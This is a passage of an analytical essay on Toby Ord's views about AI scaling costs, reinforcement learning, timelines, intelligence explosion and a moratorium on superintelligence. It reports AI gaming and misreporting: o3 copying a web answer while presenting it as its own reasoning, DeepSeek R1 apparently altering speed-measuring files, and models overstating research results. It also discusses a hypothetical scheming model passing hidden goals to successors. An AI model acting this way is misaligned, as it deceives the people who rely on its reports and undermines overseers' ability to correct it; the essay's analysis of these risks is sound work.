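Ord also complained that the o3 released to customers scored about 50%, against roughly 80% for the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. He suspected that practice explained much of the gap, and OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public practice puzzles. But the released o3 was a different model with less compute available, and on its high setting it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the practice helped.

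The episode summary in *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand* states that o3 was "no more efficient than its predecessor", o1. Ord was more careful in his essay, where he wrote that the chart could not settle whether o3 was better for the same money, and that it probably was. ARC Prize went further and denied that brute force explained the scores, since no amount of compute would have got them out of GPT-4. It also found that earlier models working through a single line of reasoning levelled off at around 30%, well below the released o3. Ord was right about the chart, but the summary turned his fair complaint about the evidence into a claim that the evidence contradicts.

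His forecast from the same essay did worse. He estimated that better algorithms made AI about three times cheaper each year and better hardware another 1.4 times, for a combined rate of roughly fourfold. At that rate a thousandfold fall would take five years, so he saw OpenAI's result as a glimpse of 2030. One year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on the same benchmark at about $12 a puzzle, about 390 times less than the o3 preview, according to OpenAI figures in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. At Ord's rate that fall would have taken more than four years, and even Wiblin's rate was far too slow. But this is one famous benchmark that companies had every reason to work on, so prices elsewhere may have fallen less.

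### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

A model cannot simply reason for ten times longer, because its reasoning becomes incoherent. Companies use reinforcement learning to train it to stay coherent. They give it problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and reward the chains of reasoning that reach the correct answer.

Ord expected the gains from reinforcement learning to be narrower than those from pre-training. When DeepMind used reinforcement learning on about fifty Atari games, it had to train a separate agent for each game, and skill at one did not carry over to the others. People who win programming contests tend to be clever in general, but he saw no guarantee that an AI that wins them would be too. Computers have been better than people at multiplication for decades, and nobody takes that as a sign of wider intelligence.

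He and Wiblin also expected more reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend. Ord had found a case in OpenAI's launch material for o3. A puzzle showed the numbers 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 and a question mark, with a note that the answer was not 6. The numbers are laid out like the positions of a gear stick, so the answer is R, for reverse. While reasoning, o3 searched the web for the puzzle, reached a page that explained it, and then wrote as though it had just thought of cars. In another case, a company announced that DeepSeek's R1 model had made some of the company's code up to 100 times faster. The results were spurious, and Ord thought that in some cases the model had altered the files that measured the speed.

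In both cases the model fooled the people who were promoting it, which is more worrying than cheating in a test designed to provoke cheating. Wiblin hoped such failures would serve as warnings, but Ord wasn't sure, because people might get used to them.

### Turning long thought into quick intuition

Much of Ord's argument about costs depends on companies using the extra inference to serve customers. If they use it during training, they pay for it once, and progress could become explosive.

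Ord's model for this was AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go through a method called iterated distillation and amplification. It began with a network that judged positions without looking ahead. DeepMind had the program play out many games from each position, which produced much better moves but took perhaps a thousand times the compute. It then trained the network to produce those moves immediately, and the improved network found even better moves in the next round. Ord recalled that DeepMind repeated this more than a thousand times. The program far surpassed the best human players before it stopped improving.

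A company could do the same with language by letting a model reason at great length and training its successor to give the final answer immediately. Ord put the chance of this exact method working at perhaps 10%, but thought there was a substantial chance that something like it would. The main obstacle is that success is harder to measure in language than in Go, which has a clear winner. For example, a company can't send 10,000 emails to a regulator to find out which one is persuasive.

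In one of his later essays on reinforcement learning, Ord compared an Anthropic reasoning model with the model he assumed it was built from, on three tests of mathematics and science. Between 63% and 92% of the improvement came from longer reasoning, and the rest from the model being better at a given length. He concluded that most recent progress was of the kind that users pay for each time they use a model. The best reply to these essays is that the next model may be able to learn from those long answers, in which case the money spent producing them would also help to train it.

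Ord also argues that reinforcement learning scales very poorly. Pre-training gives a model something to learn from at every word, while a long chain of reasoning may get only one piece of feedback, at the end. In *The Scaling Series*, Ord estimates that this cuts the information gained per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. From OpenAI's charts, he estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. If a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 equals the gain from 1,000 times more inference, it would take a million times more reinforcement learning.

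The early gains from reinforcement learning were cheap only because companies started from almost nothing. Raising its compute from 1% of the pre-training compute to 10% adds less than a tenth to the total cost. Once the two are equal, as they seemed to be for xAI's Grok 4 by July 2025, the next tenfold increase makes the whole run 5.5 times as expensive. In October 2025, Ord wrote that we may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. This assumes that companies keep using the same methods, and they have a strong incentive to find better ones. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he allowed that new kinds of scaling might keep arriving when needed, as happened with Moore's law.

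### What an hour of AI work costs

METR, a research organisation, measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can do, based on how long the tasks would take a person. The task length at which an agent succeeds half the time had been doubling about every seven months. In December 2025 Ord asked whether the cost was rising even faster. If so, the record-holding agents would be like Formula 1 cars, showing what is possible rather than what is practical.

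Ord used a METR chart to work out what AI agents cost per hour of human work. A software engineer cost about $120 an hour. At their most economical, the agents ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 to $40 for o3. They cost far more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 went from $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350, for work that failed half the time. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He warned that the chart covered few models and that the OpenAI prices might be several times too high.

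In the discussion thread, Ben West asked about OpenAI's response that the value of the work is also growing exponentially. OpenAI's compute and revenue had both tripled each year. Ord believed the numbers but doubted that compute was driving revenue. He thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a LessWrong post, raises a different objection, that a single $100,000 query could be a bargain if it solved an open research problem that a $100 query could not. AI systems have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

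Ord told West in February 2026 that he expected progress to slow a little that year and appreciably from 2027, with scaling perhaps half as important to progress as it had been. So far there is little sign of a slowdown. Claude Opus 4.1 could complete two-hour tasks in August 2025, and doubling every seven months would bring that to about ten hours by December 2026. Leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Ord had said that METR's measure of task length might keep rising anyway, because it ignores cost and companies can keep paying for longer runs. A fair test of his view would track both the price of a fixed piece of work and the length of the longest task.

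## When transformative AI might arrive and whether to stop short of superintelligence

Ord recorded his fifth interview on 2 July 2026. Wiblin began by asking whether recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces its successors, would lead to an explosion in what AI can do. Ord answered "No," then qualified this by saying that an explosion was unlikely but credible, and that the possibility was one of the biggest issues in AI.

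### From Good's machine to today's laboratories

The mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo the entire research community at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so it would build a better machine, which would build a better one still, and people would never need to invent anything again. But in Good's scenario, people have to build the first ultraintelligent machine without help from one.

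Around 2000, Yudkowsky suggested that a program well below human level might become superintelligent if it were good at improving its own code. Its author would run the program on itself for a thousand rounds of improvement, perhaps within a day. The author would have no chance to correct mistakes along the way, and would have to get human values exactly right at the start, in a system that might not even understand English. About fifteen years ago, Ord noticed how much of Yudkowsky's case for danger came from this process. He wondered about a moratorium on it, but it was hard to interest anyone in banning something that nobody could do.

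AI companies now expect a more gradual process, in which thousands of researchers hand more and more of their work to AI. In an early example, a DeepMind system found a slightly faster way to multiply matrices, a basic operation in AI. Ord guessed this might speed up the next chips by one part in a thousand. AI now contributes much more by writing code. Ord thinks this gradual process is somewhat safer than Yudkowsky's version because people can watch what happens and change course.

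He doubts that it will explode, because AI research is much more than programming. Programmers type in what they already know they want, but researchers often don't know what change to the system would solve the problem. If coding took up half of all research time, for example, making it instantaneous would only double the pace of research, because the other half would take as long as before.

Wiblin (2026) makes a similar point in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode he recorded the day after the interview. He thinks unlimited instant code might not even double the speed of research. A researcher told him that some tasks that took a year of a PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon, but that such gains had only kept progress roughly steady. A company that automated its whole staff would still have to wait for chips to run its experiments.

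Ord thinks an intelligence explosion is quite plausible if AI can completely replace researchers, though even then progress might level off as the systems get more complex. His colleague Tom Davidson's best guess is about five years of progress in one year, followed by a plateau. Ord calls the five years guesswork and adds that a lot depends on where the plateau is. The last five years of progress, squeezed into one, would have been very disruptive but would have left us with a fairly manageable technology, which may not be true of the next five.

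### Four dangers

Ord worries about even a short burst of self-improvement, because AI may speed up work on capabilities more than work on alignment or governance, leaving people less prepared for each level of capability than they would otherwise be. The companies' main answer is to use AI for safety work too. But as Wiblin pointed out when introducing an interview with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, none of them has committed to a specific amount of AI labour it would redirect.

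Misalignment could also pass from one model to the next. If GPT-8 secretly pursued its own goals while helping design GPT-9, it would have a reason to build those goals into GPT-9, and one misaligned model could make all the later ones misaligned.

Ord's third worry is that society would lose its warning shots. People learned to regulate cars while cars were slow and rare. If AI makes five years of progress in one year, the model that would have caused a frightening but manageable accident may never be built.

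Finally, the leader could pull far ahead. A laboratory one year behind its rival normally stays about one year behind, but if the rival goes through Davidson's burst first, the gap grows to about five years' worth of ordinary progress. This larger gap makes racing more attractive and concentrates power in whoever wins.

Ord wants researchers to look for separate remedies for these dangers. They will probably be needed, because a speed limit on AI progress would help with three of the dangers, but a scheming model could still corrupt its successor even if progress were slow.

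### A median of 2038

Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038. His 80% interval runs from about three years to more than a hundred, with a 10% chance on either side. He puts the chance that it arrives within five years at around 20%.

In 2025 he had told 80,000 Hours that the chance of AGI by 2030, on the companies' own demanding definitions, was "maybe a quarter". Transformative AI is a higher bar than AGI, so we can't tell from these figures whether he became more or less cautious, but he didn't revise his view dramatically in a year when many others did.

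Ord listed 14 mistakes people make about timelines. The most important is to assume that the current benchmark is the last one. AI went from recognising a few percent of handwritten digits to nearly all of them, then made similar progress with photographs, and later with a hard mathematics exam for American school students. Each time, people could predict roughly when AI would master the test, but not how many more tests would follow. Ord used to think there might be one more, but now he wonders whether there could be ten.

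He makes the same complaint about METR's chart of the length of tasks AI can complete. Even if the trend continues perfectly, nobody knows what length corresponds to transformative AI. This is true, but it matters less on an exponential trend. Wiblin reports that the length had been doubling every four months since mid-2024, and that the best systems often completed tasks of 12 to 24 hours. Starting from 16 hours, that pace reaches a working year of 2,000 hours in about 28 months and a ten-year project in about 41, so a tenfold error in the required length would move the date by only about 13 months.

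Ord's decades of uncertainty depend on the trend slowing down or the chart leaving out something important, and he expects both. Companies have expanded quickly by diverting chip production from phones and computers to AI, which they can't do forever. METR's tasks also mostly have clear answers, and AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer and reward success. An AI learning to run a café this way might first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Ord thinks people once wrongly assumed that a system able to prove new theorems could also run a café.

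Another mistake on Ord's list is to forecast when AI could arrive instead of when it will. He thinks there is at least a 10% chance that deliberate choices, such as a treaty, keep transformative AI from arriving by 2040, and his forecast includes that chance. Wiblin objected that he wants to know when it becomes technically possible, because that sets the deadline for agreeing what to do about it. Wiblin is right for that purpose, because someone who takes 2038 as the deadline for negotiating a treaty is relying on a date that is late partly because the forecast allows for the treaty succeeding.

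### The case for sooner

Wiblin shortened his timelines by about a year during the first half of 2026. He thought fully automated AI research was imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, though he still saw a very real chance of slower progress lasting until the mid-2030s. Useful agents had arrived about a year earlier than he expected. Anthropic said that Claude, its model, wrote 80% of the code the company merged, and that each employee was shipping eight times as much code as 18 months before. Wiblin also agreed with Christiano, who wrote in March that there were no longer strong quantitative signs that transformative AI was not coming soon, and that timelines of one to four years fitted existing trends.

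Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. When Anthropic compared research decisions, using AI to judge the answers, its model Mythos suggested a better direction in 64% of cases where researchers already thought they had gone wrong, and in 20% of cases where they thought they had chosen well.

AI was also still poor at the messy work Ord had in mind. An AI managing a real café in Stockholm hired two baristas and got the electricity connected, but it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no way to cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Wiblin did not know whether AI was improving faster at messy tasks or at tidy ones, and considered this one of the most important open questions in forecasting.

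But Wiblin suggested to Ord that AI might be able to improve itself without being able to run a café. Skill at coding and decent intuition about AI research might be enough. Companies could also pay people to grade messy work, which by some estimates would only double the cost of a training run. Ord agreed that these routes were possible and said he too was very worried about short timelines.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads forecasting at the AI Futures Project, is one of the best-known advocates of short timelines. Ord described Kokotajlo's forecast in July as a 10% chance within nine months, a median of four years and a 90% chance within 14 years. He pointed out that even this forecast leaves a 10% chance of arrival after 2040. Wiblin was wary of relying on that long tail, since Kokotajlo's group has spent much more effort modelling fast scenarios than slow ones, and the tail may be little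 more than an allowance for being wrong.

Ord objected to the advice that everyone should drop projects that won't produce results within a year. A 20% chance that transformative AI arrives first reduces the expected value of a five-year project by 20%, which is a small loss if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that work aimed at short timelines has other advantages, since fewer people do it and it is easier to plan for a world like today's. Ord accepted nearly all of this, but thought it applied better to people already working on AI safety than to, say, someone starting a career in government.

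### Theorems and training methods

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly the same distance apart. Ord was impressed, but thought mathematicians who feared for their jobs were forgetting the most creative part of their work. Even a machine that could settle any statement in a microsecond would need someone to choose which statements were worth settling. Inventing whole theories, such as calculus or Claude Shannon's theory of information, is a further step, and Ord said AI hadn't shown it could do this at all.

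AI has since gone much further. In November it proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The same month, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects a whole network. It uses no randomness, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Finding such an algorithm had been an open problem for decades. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

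Ord's distinction still holds, since people had posed both problems long before. But it is now less reassuring about self-improvement. The algorithm is a new method for reaching a goal that people had already stated, and much of AI research has the same form. For example, a company can aim for a model that learns more from the same compute without inventing a new science. If AI can find new methods for old goals, it may be able to speed up AI research without founding a new science the way Shannon did.

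The best direct test points the other way. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models overstated their results, which fits Ord's complaint in July that AI systems write to convince the reader. A training method has to be tried out, which is slower and more expensive than checking a mathematical proof line by line.

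This was a single task, and a large laboratory could spend far more on it. The model behind the network algorithm, GPT-6.2 Astra, is also newer than the two that failed. Epoch AI tried two newer models, which did better but didn't fully solve the task, and those models already knew of the human method. So there is still no clean test of whether the current generation can do this kind of research. The mathematics should shorten the timelines of anyone who, like Ord in July, gave much weight to AI's lack of original ideas, though it is little evidence about cafés.

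### The case for a moratorium

Ord prefers the word "moratorium" to "pause" because a pause implies that everyone wants development to go ahead, just not yet. Under a moratorium, development stops until society sees a compelling reason to resume. He compared it to a family that decides not to go skydiving, but might reconsider if a child brought good evidence that it was safe.

His simplest argument is that a 1% chance of human extinction means about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War, yet humanity makes nothing like a wartime effort to prevent them. He also thinks that a few companies have no right to decide for everyone whether to build superintelligence, and that building it would be very hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it.

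Delaying superintelligence could also mean deaths that it would have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a moratorium would lead to six million more deaths a year, and after about 13 years the total would match the expected deaths from a 1% risk of extinction. For a 10% risk, that would take more than a century. This calculation favors the case against a moratorium, because it assumes that weaker AI, which Ord's moratorium would allow, could not deliver any of the same medical progress, and because it leaves out future generations, who matter most in Ord's view. But it also leaves out the chance that a moratorium would only postpone the danger, without making superintelligence any safer.

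Ord says he doesn't know where to draw the line. The limit could apply to AI's capabilities, to how fast they grow, or to the computing power that companies use to automate their own research. In 2025, Wiblin complained that people dismiss AI rules for having arbitrary thresholds, even though every speed limit has one. Ord added that the law also forbids reckless driving, which is much harder to define than speeding. He also said that AI was less regulated than lamps.

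### Rivals and chips

In 2025 Ord told 80,000 Hours that he thought, on the evidence we have, building superintelligence was against the interests of both the US and China, so neither would gain by breaking an agreement not to build it. The usual objection to stopping is that China would carry on if the US stopped. People often describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Ord thought the two countries were probably not in that situation.

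That depends on what their leaders believe. A leader who puts the danger at 1% and expects the winner to dominate the world may still want to race. Even a frightened leader might race if the other side seemed certain to race anyway.

Ord expects leaders to become frightened of AI. In early 2020 he cancelled an American book tour because he had studied the COVID-19 figures, and two weeks later the need to cancel was obvious to anyone. As AI systems get close to being able to take over, he thinks the danger will become just as obvious. But those warnings depend on gradual progress, and his third danger is that self-improvement would remove them. If that happened, a treaty would be most needed but also hardest to reach in time.

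Ord also argues that trying to reach superintelligence first is a bad strategy. If the US were about to build something that could disarm China, China would have a strong incentive to threaten nuclear war before its arsenal became worthless. He compares the plan to moving a chess queen to a square where the opponent can take it and hoping they don't notice.

Each side would still need to check that the other was keeping its word. Ord thinks people give up on this problem after less than a day's thought. In his telling, when the US and the Soviet Union wanted to cut their bomber fleets, someone eventually realised that they could saw the planes in half on the runway and pull the halves apart, in view of the other side's spy planes. He told Wiblin that something similar might work for AI chips. The US and China could each bring a million chips to Geneva, test the other's, and then destroy them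 all or hand them to an international body for humanitarian work.

This scheme is attractive because neither side has to know how many chips the other has. But equal cuts favour whoever has more. If the US has ten million chips and China has two million, and each gives up a million, the US goes from having five times as many as China to nine times as many. China would presumably insist on proportional cuts, which require knowing the totals, and chips are much easier to hide than bombers. Ord's broader point, that people have barely begun to look for solutions, is more convincing than this proposal.

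Wiblin also objected that if chip factories kept running during a moratorium, companies would stockpile compute and crowd just below the limit, ready to race as soon as it lifted. Ord replied that governments could act further up the supply chain, where a single company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. Wiblin thought that would be hard to do. Ord also suggested that a moratorium might become easier to keep over time, as investors wrote off their losses and people got used to it.

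### Making people not want to

Ord puts more faith in moral norms than most people who write about AI policy. A century ago, many intellectuals assumed that people would redesign their descendants once they knew how. When scientists later came close to being able to clone humans and make inheritable changes to their genes, many were privately uneasy. As Ord described it to 80,000 Hours in 2025, they discussed it in public and decided not to go ahead. He gave a similar moratorium on AI beyond human level a 5% to 10% chance of working, and argued that this chance was too valuable to give up.

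He conceded that the temptation is stronger with AI. A country that genetically engineered its children would have to wait a generation for any advantage, while an AI company could profit within months. The norm against editing embryos hasn't held perfectly, either. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had altered, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. A norm that stops nearly everyone works well enough for gene editing, but a single defector might be able to build a dangerous superintelligence.

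Norms may work better for narrower rules. Today's models reason largely in ordinary language, which lets researchers read much of their thinking. Ord wants a ban on methods that would make this reasoning unreadable, and said inventing such a method might be the worst piece of research anyone has ever done if it gave a real competitive advantage. Many researchers already dislike the idea of using such methods, and as far as Wiblin knew, no company had gone far in developing them, so none would lose much by agreeing to a ban. Violations might be hard to detect, but both men thought whistleblowers could help.

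Wiblin has become more supportive of slowing AI development. Ord signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months, but Wiblin declined to. By July 2026 Wiblin thought the benefits of slowing down would soon outweigh the drawbacks, and he noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all wanted the world to develop the ability to pause together.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since announced a unilateral slowdown. On 30 November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In Ord's terms this is a pause, since Anthropic expects to start pre-training in January. Its smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December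 2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Amodei also said that Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The delay would give its staff time to catch a scheming model before it can help design the next one, although Ord isn't sure they could detect one.
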